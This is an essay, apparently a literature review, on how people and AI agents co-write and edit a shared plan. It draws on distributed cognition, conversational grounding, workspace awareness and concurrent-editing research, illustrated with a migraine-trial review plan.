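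Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, come close to the first prediction from research on writing. They reviewed 28 publications, mostly from two academic databases, on how people write together to see which theories still apply when an AI does some of the writing. They ran no experiment, and they limit their conclusions to writing at work.

Yukita and colleagues start from a model that Flower and Hayes published in 1981, in which writers plan, put ideas into words and review, and can switch between these activities at any moment. They argue that when an AI puts the ideas into words, the writer plans, delegates and reviews instead. They think this takes the writer out of the thinking, so that the writer feels less ownership of the text and watches less carefully for errors. For the last point they rely on an earlier study of people who wrote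 essays with ChatGPT. If they are right, a writer who delegates becomes something like the ship's evaluator, who sees the work only after somebody else has done it.

Yukita and colleagues see the main problem as the difficulty of reviewing fully developed text, so they propose that AI tools produce text in small pieces, which they compare to prototypes. The writer reads a few short pieces, reorders them, adds text or instructions, and asks for another round. The writer presses a button for the full version only when the pieces look right. Their sketches of the interface are speculative, and they report no tests of them.

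In the migraine review, the agent might first offer one line about each drug, so the person could notice a missing drug before there were any paragraphs to rewrite. Small pieces should be easier to check, but two pieces that look fine separately can still contradict each other. To help with this, Yukita and colleagues suggest a diagram of how the parts of the document fit together, which the person could consult as the text changes.

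Yukita and colleagues also suggest that AI writing tools should give more help with revising and less with planning. They base this partly on a study of professional writers, who kept fewer of an AI's high-level ideas, such as plot ideas, than of its rewritten passages. That seems a weak reason to give less help with research plans, especially as they exclude fiction from their conclusions. Unlike a bad plot idea, which is easy to ignore, a bad minimum in step 3 affects everything after it.

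### Treating pilots and cards alike

Hutchins describes a navigation team and its instruments as a system that perceives, remembers and can even show confirmation bias. According to Blomberg, Hutchins isn't entirely consistent about how literally he means this, but he denies that it is a metaphor when he addresses the question directly. HCI researchers still apply the theory to people and objects alike. *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) models how people analyse data across several devices, and treats a glance at a colleague, a note on paper and a gesture on a tablet as "the same kind of event".

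An obvious objection is that treating people and documents as one system hides the most important differences between them. If the second pilot picks the card for the wrong weight, a person may notice the mistake but the card can't, and no one could hold the card responsible for an accident.

Some philosophers object to calling the whole system cognitive. Blomberg discusses Adams and Aizawa, who accept that a navigation team carries out a computation but hold that cognition in fact happens only in brains. Rupert also sees no explanatory benefit in calling such a team cognitive. The HCI researchers Kaptelinin and Nardi have the more practical concern that the theory suits highly structured work with an overall goal, such as bringing a ship into port. The migraine review probably fits that description, but someone who opens a blank page with an AI to find out what they think about a subject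 may not have such a clear goal.

Kirsh (1999), in *Distributed Cognition, Coordination and Environment Design*, replies to the charge that distributed cognition treats everything alike. People are "key players" in these systems but not the only influences on what happens, and where we draw the line between a person and their surroundings depends on what we want to explain. For example, some guitarists pluck with a fingernail and others with a pick. We can treat the nail and the pick as the same thing when explaining how guitarists produce a particular sound, but we may have to separate them when explaining differences in fine control.

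Hutchins also allows for a difference between people and things. He describes what happens inside the pilots separately from what happens around them, and notes that the pilots must supply the meaning of each region of the dial, because the dial doesn't show which wing setting goes with each region. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he locates that cognitive life in the ways people jointly engage with things, which gives people a role that the things don't have.

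I think this reply works for a cockpit, where everyone already knows that pilots can notice mistakes and cards can't.

 

Seifert and Hutchins's explanation of how crews catch errors relies on that difference throughout, since it depends on careers, attention and an expert's guess about what a novice was thinking. It is much less clear which of these human abilities to assume in a language model.

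### Crew member or instrument

Yukita and colleagues regard AI as a tool, not a teammate, because it has no intentions of its own for the text and can't be accountable for it. They argue that writers can use it to work out their own goals but shouldn't expect it to share the thinking as a colleague would. In *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, Davis (2026) describes AI systems as participants and wants researchers to study how the exchange between person and system develops over time instead of judging the output alone. Davis's paper is a position paper with no experiment, so neither side has tested its description against the other.

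Describing the model as an instrument correctly leaves responsibility with the people who publish the migraine review. But cockpit instruments are useful largely because they do one thing predictably. The card for 122,000 pounds always gives 227 knots, while a model given the same plan twice may write two different summaries. A model also does things no gauge can, such as choosing the original minimum of 100, and it might point out that the new minimum of 50 contradicts a later sentence. Someone who thinks of it as an instrument may fail to question its choices or ask for its objections.

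Describing the model as a crew member covers those choices and objections, but also suggests abilities the model may lack. A navigator overhears what is happening on the bridge, while the model has only its context. A novice can learn from a correction and do better on the next watch, but the model will start the next review without the correction unless the software saves it and puts it back into the context. A person who has extracted figures from hundreds of papers knows how people misread tables, but that may not help much in predicting how a model misreads them.

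In his account of driving, Kirsh expected computers to make more of the detailed decisions about how a car behaves while the driver kept overall control. On that view, the same model could be an instrument when it removes duplicate reports and more like a crew member when it points out possible problems with the plan.

Seifert and Hutchins's conditions for catching errors show more specifically what to expect of the model. Suppose the person wants it to check the migraine plan for contradictions. It has access only if the software sends the whole plan. It probably has the knowledge to see that minimums of 50 and 100 conflict. The person could plant a contradiction to test whether it attends to both numbers. Its perspective may be the weakest point, because a model that wrote the plan is checking its own work and lacks the fresh view that the plotter brings to somebody else's bearings.

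Shared training is harder to test. Two experienced medical reviewers would probably know whether "at least 50 patients" means patients who entered a trial or patients who finished it, or would know to ask. The model has learned from much writing by such reviewers, but the plan doesn't show which number it will use.

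## Common ground: how partners come to read a text the same way

Two colleagues writing the migraine plan together could settle with one question whether "at least 50 patients" in step 3 means patients who entered a trial or patients who finished it. The answer would become part of their common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Even if both already count the patients who entered, each needs to know that the other does too, or they will have to check again when a borderline trial turns up.

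Clark and Brennan call the work of establishing this grounding. Partners keep at it until they both believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purpose. (Groups sometimes cooperate with less agreement than this, as research on boundary objects shows.)

In one recorded conversation, Alan asked Barbara whether she and her husband had a car, but stumbled over the last word. Barbara said "have a car?", Alan said "yeah", and she then answered no. Alan had spoken his whole question at the start, but he hadn't yet succeeded in asking it. Clark and Brennan therefore divide a contribution into a presentation, in which one partner says or writes something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it.

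Until then, the listener may have missed the message, noticed it without catching the words, or caught the words without understanding them. An edit to the plan can fail at the same points. The software may never send the 50 to the model, or it may send a note that the plan has changed without the new text. If it puts "at least 50 patients" into the model's context, the model has the right words but may still count the wrong patients.

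People look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod, continued attention or a relevant reply, rather than just waiting for signs of trouble. How much evidence they need depends on what they are doing. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would make it useless. If an agent repeated "50" back, the person would know that it had the right number, but not which patients it would count. People often check a meaning by putting it in other words, and an agent could do the same by writing "I will include trials that at least 50 patients entered, even if fewer finished."

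Clark and Brennan's definition assumes two partners with beliefs about each other, and it is disputed whether a language model has beliefs. A more practical question is whether the model treats the 50 as the person meant it in cases the plan doesn't mention, such as a trial that 60 people entered and 45 finished. If it does, that may be enough understanding for the review. But the person has to test the model to find out, whereas with an experienced colleague they could assume a good deal from shared training.

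### Scoring a conversation, a chat and a page

Clark and Brennan think partners try to minimise their combined work, so a speaker will often say something rough and let the listener help fix it. They list eight properties of a medium that affect how much work this takes. The table applies these properties to three ways of settling step 3: two colleagues talking at a table, a person typing to a model in a chat, and a person editing a plan that an agent also works from.

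| Property | Colleagues at a table | Chat with a model | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: same physical surroundings | Yes | No | No |
| Visibility: partners can see each other | Yes | No | No |
| Audibility: partners can hear each other | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality: messages arrive as they are produced | Yes | Roughly, once sent | Only if the software sends edits at once |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at the same time | Yes | Usually not | Often |
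| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | No, since edits can go anywhere |
| Reviewability: earlier messages remain available | No | Yes | Yes, if the software keeps old versions |
| Revisability: the sender can revise privately before sending | No | Yes | Only if the software waits |

Clark and Brennan also list eleven costs. In the next table, the first two fall on the speaker, the next two on the listener, and the rest on both. The scores are estimates, not measurements, based on applying Clark and Brennan's reasoning to the migraine plan.

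| Cost | Colleagues at a table | Chat with a model | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating the message | Low | Medium | Low for a number, higher for a reason |
| Producing it | Low | Medium | Low |
| Receiving it | Low | Medium, or high for long replies | Medium |
| Understanding it | Low | Medium | High if the reason is missing |
| Starting up | Low | Low | Low if an edit alerts the agent |
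| Delaying to think | High | Low | Low |
| Losing precise timing | None | Medium | High |
| Changing speakers | Low | Low | Medium, since an edit has no clear end |
| Displaying or pointing to something | Low | High | Low |
| Making a mistake | Low | Medium | High once the agent has acted on it |
| Repairing a mistake | Low | Medium | Low before the run, high after it |

The page is most useful for pointing. In a chat, the person has to write something like "in the third step, lower the minimum number of patients to 50", while on the page they can change the number directly. They can also take as long as they like, whereas a long silence would seem odd in a face-to-face conversation. The page is less useful for turn-taking, because after typing 50 the person may be about to change step 5 as well, and an agent that starts work immediately could act on an unfinished edit.

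Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, observes that people tend to ground larger instalments when their messages last and they are in different places. The migraine plan is a large instalment of six steps. If the person approves it as a whole, a misreading of step 3 may go unnoticed until the summary arrives. In a face-to-face conversation, the misreading could come up before anyone got to step 4.

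### Why a shared view saves words

A person and an agent can both see the plan in some form, and puzzle experiments suggest how much that might help. In *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) put pairs of students in separate rooms with a voice link. The Helper saw the finished puzzle and described it to the Worker, who chose four of eight pieces and arranged them on a screen.

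In the first experiment, 12 pairs each solved 24 puzzles. Sometimes the Helper saw the Worker's puzzle area live, sometimes with a three-second delay, and sometimes not at all. Pairs averaged 51 seconds with the live view, 69 with the delay and 75 without a view, but the last two times did not differ significantly. The live view helped most when the pieces had tartan patterns, which are harder to describe than plain colours.

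Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, had earlier analysed what people said in a similar experiment, also with 12 pairs. After adjusting for time, they found that pairs used fewer than half as many words with a live view as without one. Most of the reduction came from the Workers. When the Helper couldn't see the puzzle, the Worker had to announce each success, but when the Helper could see it, moving the right piece was enough.

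Seeing the move was also better evidence than hearing about it. In one conversation from the later study, a Worker without a shared view said "I got it", which could have meant that he understood the description or had picked up the piece. The Helper kept describing the piece until he said it again. A shared view also helped Helpers plan what to say. A Helper who knew that both of them could see the pieces could say "the one on the left" instead of listing the piece's stripes.

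The second experiment tested whether people also need to see things in the same orientation. For some puzzles, the experimenters flipped and rotated the Helper's view, so "left" no longer meant the same thing to both students. They transformed the Helper's picture of the finished puzzle to match, so the Helper could still tell how far the Worker had got. The 32 pairs took an average of 37 seconds with matching views and 86 seconds with different ones. When the views differed, the pairs used fewer phrases like "to the right of" but did not talk more about how far along they were, which suggests that they had trouble describing things, not following progress.

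These results support two predictions about the migraine plan. The first is that people will need to ask an agent fewer questions if they can see what it does with an edit. For example, when a person types 50 in step 3, the page could show the list of included trials growing from 14 to 22. If the page shows only the 50, the person knows only that the page has stored it.

The second prediction is that sharing the same content won't be enough if each partner gets it in a different form. The person may write "shorten the bit on the right" to a model that has received the page as a string of text with no right-hand side. "Shorten step 5" should work better, because the number is in both versions. A model doesn't have to mentally rotate a picture, so we can't use the extra 49 seconds to estimate how badly it would do.

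The students in the 2004 experiment also knew what their partners could see, because they learned before each puzzle whether the Helper would have a live view, a delayed one or none. A person editing an AI's plan often doesn't know whether the model has received the latest version, and can't safely leave things unsaid until they know it has.

### What a photocopier could tell about its users

At Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, Suchman (1985) studied what happens when people and a machine have very different access to the same task. The machine was a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Suchman published the study, *Plans and Situated Actions*, as a book in 1987.

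The help system first asked what the user wanted to copy and how. It used the answers to select a plan, which it presented as instructions on a series of screens. Each screen ended with an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover or pressing a button, and that action brought up the next screen. Suchman videotaped people using the system for the first time. Some worked in pairs, which was useful because they explained to each other what they thought was going on.

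To analyse the tapes, Suchman divided each session into four columns: what the users did that the machine couldn't detect, what they did that it could detect, what the machine showed them, and why it was designed to show that. Most of what made the users' behaviour understandable was in the first column. They read instructions aloud, pointed, tried to work out what a "registration guide" was and struggled with a latch. The machine had access only to the actions in the second column, which Suchman compares to watching the users through a keyhole.

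The users treated each new screen as a reply, or in Clark and Brennan's terms, a relevant next turn. If they followed five instructions and a new screen appeared, they could reasonably conclude that they had done all five correctly, although the machine had detected only the last action.

Sometimes this worked by luck. Two users copying a bound document decided to start again with a reduced image. One predicted that the machine would soon show them a start button, because it had done so before, and it did. The machine had no record of what they had done before and couldn't detect whether there was a document on the glass. It skipped the instructions for raising the cover and placing the document because it detected that the cover was closed.

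On another occasion, the copies came out with their pages in the wrong order. The users saw their next try as a second attempt at the same job. The machine couldn't detect the page order and handled the try as just another run of the procedure, and this time that mismatch caused trouble.

Suchman's evidence is a close analysis of particular sessions with one machine, so it doesn't show how often such misunderstandings happen. A language model receives far more than the copier did. When edits are recorded, it can get the whole plan, the new number and a note that the person changed it, which closes part of the gap by moving a good deal from Suchman's first column into the second.

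The reasons usually stay in the first column. Suppose the person first typed 60, then settled on 50 after reading about an older drug that researchers had tested only in small trials and discussing the number with a colleague. The agent receives only "at least 50 patients". When it finds a trial of the older drug with 48 patients, it leaves the trial out, as instructed. A colleague who knew the reason for the number would probably have mentioned the trial. A comment beside the number, such as "low enough to keep the older drug in", would give the agent a chance to do the same.

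The person editing the plan also can't see why the agent proposed 100, just as the copier's users couldn't see the fourth column. They may take the agent's next message, "Now extracting data from the included trials", as confirmation that it has applied the new minimum, because they expect that step to come next. But the agent could have sent the same message if it had used the old number.

### Four conditions for working together

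Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, ask what a machine would need to be a proper partner. They start from four requirements for joint work among people: participants must agree to work together, be able to predict each other, be able to direct each other, and maintain common ground. The paper argues from earlier research and reports no experiment.

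Klein and colleagues call the agreement a Basic Compact. It is often unspoken, and it commits people to putting shared goals ahead of some of their own, correcting misunderstandings when they notice them, and telling the others if they are dropping out. They wrote in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could fully enter into one. A language model can write that it will do all of this and still not do it. For the migraine review, the most important commitment is probably telling the others when something has stopped working. If ClinicalTrials.gov stops responding, the agent should report that it searched only PubMed. Developers can train a model to do this and also make the surrounding software report failed searches, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model alone.

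Predicting what a partner will do is harder when the partner is a machine. Colleagues learn each other's habits by working together, and they often guess what someone will do by imagining what they would do themselves. Klein and colleagues warn that this kind of guessing doesn't usually work well with machines, and add that a more adaptable agent may be less predictable. That fits language models, which can follow an oddly worded plan but may carry out the same plan differently the next day. The plan helps by listing the steps in advance, but it doesn't show how the agent will handle cases the steps don't cover, which is where the person most needs to predict it.

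An editable plan helps most with direction, since the person can change what the agent is supposed to do without rewriting any software. Klein and colleagues want people to be able to do this as conditions change, so the minimum of 50 should ideally take effect even if the agent is already extracting data. But people direct each other, so an agent that finds no trials of the older drug above the minimum should also be able to send the person back to step 3.

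The last condition is common ground. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large display that the whole staff could see. The display didn't show the brigade commander whether one staff member had noticed the event, so he called that person to make sure. Klein and colleagues conclude that explicit procedures such as a common display are unlikely to be enough to ensure common ground.

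A shared plan has the same limitation. As in the commander's call, the person can ask the agent what the minimum is now and which trials that minimum brings in. The second question is the better test, because the agent could answer the first by copying a number from its context.

Klein and colleagues expected that agents might one day join teams as a young child or a novice can, taking language too literally and missing nuance. Today's models are much better with language than that. They can explain the difference between patients who enter a trial and patients who finish it, but they may not raise it at the right moment.

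### How often models check

Language models did poorly in the first measurements of grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and persuasion. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then used GPT-4 to label three kinds of grounding act in the human and model messages: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements.

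GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. Teachers asked for clarification in nearly 4% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in about 0.6%. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the other two collections. Shaikh and colleagues attribute part of the gap to training on people's preferences between answers, which is plausible because someone comparing two replies may prefer the one that starts the task immediately. But their results for emotional support were mixed. A version of Mistral with preference training asked fewer follow-up questions than one without it, 16% against 20%, but gave more acknowledgements.

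A later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), analysed logs of real use from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, along with conversations in which a person played the assistant. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns and the users in 6% of theirs. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

The clarification figures should be interpreted carefully because they compare people and models in different roles. When people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the models were no worse than human assistants on this measure, though the tasks weren't identical. The follow-up questions are stronger evidence of a gap, since users asked only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did.

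The models often covered several possibilities at once instead of asking. In 45% of their turns they gave more than the user had reasonably requested, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. This difference is consistent with Clark and Brennan's costs, since typing a long answer takes a person time and effort, which discourages them from writing one just in case. A model doesn't have that reason to be brief, and the user has to do the extra reading.

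A misunderstanding was also more likely right after another one. About 12% of user turns in the ChatGPT logs dealt with a misunderstanding, for example by correcting or rephrasing a request, but this rose to 30% for turns that came right after such a turn. We can't tell from the logs whether the first misunderstanding caused the second, since some requests may be harder than others. Either way, in the migraine review, a person who has had to correct the agent's reading of step 3 would have good reason to check step 4 more closely.

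These logs come from models that companies have since replaced, and newer results are less uniform. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and models, and found that models trained to reason before answering produced more questions. Llama 2 produced 276, or 327 when prompted to reason, while a small DeepSeek-R1 model produced 354. A much larger Llama 3.3 model produced the most, 383, so size may also matter.

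*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave models plans that didn't match a person's goals, which is close to giving an agent a flawed migraine plan. Under one prompt, Mistral Small asked an average of six questions, Qwen3.5 four and Gemma 4 two, so it makes little sense to talk about a single rate of asking questions for language models. Most of the questions were about how the plan fitted the goals, and fewer were only about what the goals were.

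### Asking more questions

Developers can therefore reply that the gap comes from training and prompting, and the evidence largely supports them. In the 2023 experiments, a prompt raised the share of GPT-3.5's messages that asked follow-up questions in emotional-support conversations from 11% to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Some products now ask clarifying questions by design, as ChatGPT does before it drafts a page in Space.

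Results from the same prompt show why the rate of clarifying questions isn't enough. The rate rose only to about 1%, compared with 3% for people, and the questions coincided with people's no more often than chance would predict. A model could ask ten questions about the migraine plan without asking which patients to count. Too many questions also irritate people, and deciding when one is worth the interruption is a problem for research on mixed initiative.

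*Is That Clear?* (2026) argues that answering clarifying questions may make people feel understood and so check the result less, even when it still contains errors. Acknowledgements could have the same effect. In the 2025 logs, the models acknowledged requests more than people did, often by repeating part of them, and Shaikh and colleagues think this gave users a false sense that the models had understood. For example, "I'll include trials with at least 50 patients" is polite and accurate, but it doesn't specify which patients the model will count.

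Asking about the 48-patient trial would be more useful, because the answer would show what the person meant by the minimum. The answer also needs to go into the plan. If the person replies in the chat that the older drug matters more than the exact number, but step 3 still contains only "at least 50 patients", a colleague who opens the plan the next day will have the same problem the agent had.

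## Shared workspaces: seeing what a partner is doing

A colleague who opens the migraine plan the next day may not find the reason for the 50 in step 3, but the page could still show who typed it, when, and what else that person changed. People who work together learn a lot about each other by looking at the work itself.

A shared workspace is a bounded space in which people can see and change the things they are working on, such as a whiteboard, a table covered in slides, or a document that several people have open. Workspace awareness is up-to-the-moment knowledge of who is doing what, and where, in that space. It is knowledge about people and not just the workspace's contents, for example that a colleague is in the middle of changing the 50 in step 3.

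### Reports about the work and traces in it

Dourish and Bellotti (1992), in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, looked at how early group-writing programs kept co-writers informed about each other's work. Some had people report what they were doing, for example by describing each change in a log. Others gave people fixed roles, so that everyone knew roughly what to expect from a colleague. A "reviewer", for example, could comment but not edit.

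Dourish and Bellotti saw problems with using either reports or roles to show what a partner is doing. Writing a report takes effort and mostly benefits other people. The writer has to guess what they will want to know, and the report may not arrive when they need it. A role shows what kind of work someone is doing but not its content, and people who work together change roles all the time.

They proposed that software should collect this information automatically and show it in the workspace, which they called shared feedback. They studied ShrEdit, a plain text editor that let several people type in the same document at once. They analysed videos of four groups of three designers, who each spent 90 minutes designing an unstaffed post office. The members of each group sat in separate places and talked over an audio or video link. The designers kept moving between working alone and working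 together, often because one of them noticed what another was typing. One group gave each member a window that the others could read but weren't supposed to write in, although the software didn't enforce this.

ShrEdit didn't show other people's cursors, and the designers complained about it. One designer had to ask another what he was doing, and the other replied that he was "down in the fax stuff". Four groups are a small sample. They also talked throughout, so the page was only one of their sources of information. A person and an agent usually have no voice link, so more of the information has to come from the page.

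The same approach can help people who arrive later. Dourish and Bellotti's simplest example is the change bar, a mark in the margin beside edited text. They compare such a workspace to a room where people can talk to whoever is there or leave notes for whoever comes next.

An agent's status messages, such as "Now extracting data from the included trials", are reports in Dourish and Bellotti's sense. The objection that reports take effort to write mostly doesn't apply here, because a model can write a long log without taking up anyone's time. But someone still has to read the log to find the line that matters to them, whereas a mark beside step 3 is already where they need it.

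Current editors don't always provide such marks. According to *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026), the AI tools in Google Docs and in Overleaf, an editor popular with scientists, don't show co-writers when someone is writing a prompt. Afterwards, they don't share the prompt or mark which text the AI wrote.

### Who, what and where

In *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, Gutwin and Greenberg (2001) divided workspace awareness into questions about who is present, what they are doing, where they are doing it, and what happened earlier. They drew on earlier research and their own observations of people doing puzzles, laying out newspapers and controlling air traffic. The framework covers groups of two to five people working at the same time. It is meant to help designers think, so it makes few predictions that an experiment could disprove.

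People pick up the answers in three ways:

- **Consequential communication** comes from watching someone act. When a captain reaches across the cockpit to lower the landing gear, the first officer sees the movement and doesn't need to be told.
- **Feedthrough** comes from watching things change. An air traffic controller in Calgary who can't watch a colleague handling arrivals can see an aircraft's status change from "approaching" to "landed".
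- **Intentional communication** is talking and gesturing, including remarks that other people overhear.

Gutwin and Greenberg think that seeing what a partner is doing helps people say less, coordinate their actions, offer help, decide when to join in with each other's work, and anticipate what comes next. For instance, air traffic controllers in Calgary often move their cursor over an incoming aircraft before the regional controller has handed it to them.

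Applied to the migraine plan, their questions show how much less a person can learn by watching an agent:

| Question | Clues from a colleague | Clues from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone here? | A name and a moving cursor | A name or icon, perhaps while no model is running |
| Who did that? | Text appears at the colleague's cursor | A label, if the software adds one |
| What are they doing? | Typing and deleting as they happen | Often only the finished change |
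| What are they trying to do? | Where they go next, and their habits | The plan, or a status message |
| Where are they looking? | The part of the page on their screen | None, since the whole page may be in the context |
| What did they do earlier? | Version history | Version history, and perhaps a log |

The agent does best on the last question, because software can record everything the agent does, and worst on the questions that people answer by watching each other.

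### Better designs from fewer ideas

In an experiment published in 1993, Judith Olson, Gary Olson and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether ShrEdit improved a group's work. According to Gilbert's *Group editing by computer produces good results*, 38 groups of three, mostly business students, had 90 minutes to draft a design for an automatic post office. They had to choose its services, list some of the equipment, estimate costs and benefits, and note open questions. Half the groups sat together and used ShrEdit, and the other half used paper, pencils and a whiteboard.

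The researchers scored each group's document for completeness, clarity and the quality of the design. *What Mix of Video and Audio is Useful for Small Groups* (Olson, Olson and Meader, 1995) reports average scores of 64.4 out of 80 with ShrEdit and 54.7 without it, a statistically significant difference. But the ShrEdit groups rated the quality of their discussion lower, at 4.36 compared with 4.68 for groups without it.

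Groups using ShrEdit also discussed fewer alternatives, which surprised the researchers, who had assumed that considering more ideas led to better designs. The tool seemed to reduce digressions and "harebrained ideas" too. Gary Olson suggested that people discussed fewer alternatives because they were producing and judging ideas silently, by typing and reading each other's text. This fits the results, but Olson presented it as an assumption, and counting the ideas people say aloud can't show how many they considered and dropped.

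The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of awareness either. The groups using a whiteboard also had a shared workspace and could see each other. With ShrEdit, all three people could write at once in the text they would hand in, and that alone could have made the documents more complete and easier to read.

The 1995 experiment is closer to working with an AI. Another 36 groups did the same task with ShrEdit from separate rooms, half with audio and video and half with audio only. The video groups averaged 61.5 and the audio groups 56.7, but the difference was not significant. The audio groups scored significantly lower than the earlier groups that used ShrEdit in one room, and not significantly higher than the whiteboard groups. Both kinds of remote group spent more time managing their meetings than the groups in one room. So a shared editor may help less when people can't see their partners,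 as is usual with an agent.

### Working in view

This research suggests that an AI agent should work in view of the person and make small, marked changes. If the agent lowers the minimum in step 3 from 100 to 50, the page should show the 100 crossed out beside the 50, with the agent's name. The person can then see what changed, where it changed and who changed it, and can undo that change without losing others.

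People tend to make small changes rather than retype a whole page to alter one number. A model can easily rewrite the whole page. If asked to lower the minimum, it may produce all six steps again, and the software may replace the old page with the new one.

Gutwin and Greenberg (1998), in *Design for Individuals, Design for Groups*, described a similar problem with keyboard shortcuts and menu commands. The more powerful a command is, the less other people tend to see of it. If someone deletes an item with one key, it vanishes from everyone else's screen. In one of their programs, a deleted item swelled and faded with a descending whoosh, so others had time to notice. They warned that more signals also mean more distraction.

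If the model rewrites the whole document and every difference is marked, harmless changes, such as needlessly reworded text in steps 4 to 6, get the same coloured marks as the new minimum in step 3. It would be better for the model to send an edit to step 3 alone.

A model's pauses are also hard to interpret. If a colleague's cursor stops beside the 100, they are probably thinking about that number, but an agent's cursor may stop because a search is running, the servers are busy, or the model has already finished.

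In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied how 48 people reacted to three versions of an editor with an AI. In the first, the AI made suggestions only when the writer asked. In the second, it made them unprompted as the person wrote. In the third, it also had a cursor that moved through the text and typed one character at a time. People felt that the cursor helped them understand what the AI intended, but they also felt watched, and they waited to see what it would do.

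The cursor showed where a suggestion was about to appear. But it also jittered and jumped around when the AI had nothing to suggest, because the researchers had programmed it to imitate a person reading. Those movements didn't show what the model was processing. A less lifelike but more useful signal would be a note that the model last received the page at 10:42, before the person changed step 3.

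A note like that would matter because the model receives information only when the software calls it, whereas a colleague might notice the 50 while doing something else. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a writing tool that calls its model only when the user sends a message or a monitoring program detects a change to the document. The software could call the model after every keystroke, but that would be expensive, and most keystrokes aren't worth a response.

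### Agents in team documents

Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, studied what teams do when everyone can see and use the same agents. Their editor looked much like Google Docs. Anyone could create an agent by filling in a profile with its role and skills, ask it something in a comment, or give it a task to repeat. Tasks could start at the press of a button or automatically, such as when everyone had gone offline. Agents put their suggestions in comments, which any team member could accept, and never edited the text directly.

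Thirty people, mostly students and university staff, used the editor in 14 teams for a week. They created 39 agents and treated each profile as its creator's property. Creators made ten of the 11 changes to existing agents. One participant said of a partner, "I considered his agents to be him." But people freely used each other's agents and dealt with any suggestions they found, so the suggestions became a list of decisions for the whole team. Similarly, designers who used ShrEdit read each other's windows but didn't write in them.

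Most people wanted to control when agents acted. Only seven of the 67 tasks teams created could start automatically. One participant "hated the idea of it doing stuff when I was not there", and another said people are always afraid that something will change in their documents. The agents couldn't change the text without someone's approval, so this fear was probably about AI tools in general. Another participant thought a task had produced nothing and only later found the results. But automatic tasks had some uses. One person had an agent summarise what had happened while the team was away, which is close to Dourish and Bellotti's idea of leaving notes in a room.

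The editor's logs provide the clearest evidence for working in a partner's view. Agents running tasks started 376 comments, often scattered across the document, and people accepted 16 suggestions from them. People started 92 comments and accepted 136 suggestions that agents made in reply. The replies may have done better because they appeared where the person was already looking or because the person had asked for them, and the study can't separate these explanations. Participants also found the agents wordy, possibly in part because they ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model by current standards.

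Lehmann and colleagues conclude that teams treated the agents as tools rather than as team members. Their study had no comparison group and lasted a week, which is a short time to form habits. They suggest giving agents a presence indicator like a person's coloured cursor, but Yin and colleagues' results are a reason to make sure it shows real activity.

### Two edits to one sentence

When people and agents can all change a page, as they can in ChatGPT's Pages, two of them will sometimes change the same sentence at the same time. Each works on their own copy, and the software then has to combine the edits. Suppose this happens to step 3 of the migraine plan:

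1. Both copies say "Include only trials with at least 100 patients."
2. The person replaces 100 with 50, to bring in small trials of an older drug.
3. Before that edit arrives, an agent working for a colleague who wants stricter rules adds "in each group" after "patients". For a trial comparing a drug with a placebo, its version requires 200 patients in total.
4. The software sends each edit to the other copy and merges them.
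5. Both copies now say "Include only trials with at least 50 patients in each group."

A trial with two groups therefore needs at least 100 patients, as the plan required before anyone edited it. The software has kept every word that the person and the colleague added, and the sentence reads well. But it still excludes the 64-patient trial that the person wanted to include, and it still allows a trial with 60 patients in each group, which the colleague wanted to exclude.

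The merge in step 4 is harder than it looks because replacing 100 with 50 makes the sentence one character shorter. If the software inserted the agent's words at their original position, counting from the start, they would land after the full stop. One solution, operational transformation, adjusts the position to allow for the other edit. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), this method began with an editor called GROVE, and Google Docs uses it. Another solution, the conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), can give each character a permanent identity, so "after the s in patients" means the same place in every copy. *AgentRoom* (2026) explains that with a CRDT, any two copies that have received the same edits will contain the same text.

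That guarantee covers the characters, not their meaning. If the agent had instead replaced 100 with 80, a CRDT could delete the 100 and keep both new numbers, giving a minimum of 5080 patients, an error someone would probably notice. *CodeCRDT* (2025), which had several agents write code together, reports that automatic merging never failed but couldn't detect contradictions such as two declarations of the same thing. In a preliminary check of 60 runs, the rate of such conflicts was roughly 5–10%, with large differences between tasks. Other programs can detect many contradictions in code, but no such program exists for a sentence about migraine trials.

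ShrEdit avoided some of these conflicts by locking any text that someone had selected. A lock on step 3 would have kept the two edits apart, but an agent that works for ten minutes could keep people out for that long. Gutwin and Greenberg point to earlier research suggesting that people hardly need locks if they can see what others are working on. Someone who sees a colleague's cursor in step 3 will usually wait or say something. An agent will do the same only if the software gives it the cursor's location and the model responds sensibly.

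Agents also tend to work from older text than people do. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning may be out of date if someone changes a file after the model has read it. If a partner changes 100 to 50, a person who is typing can see the change and stop mid-word, but a model that read the file a minute earlier will finish its edit as if the number were still 100.
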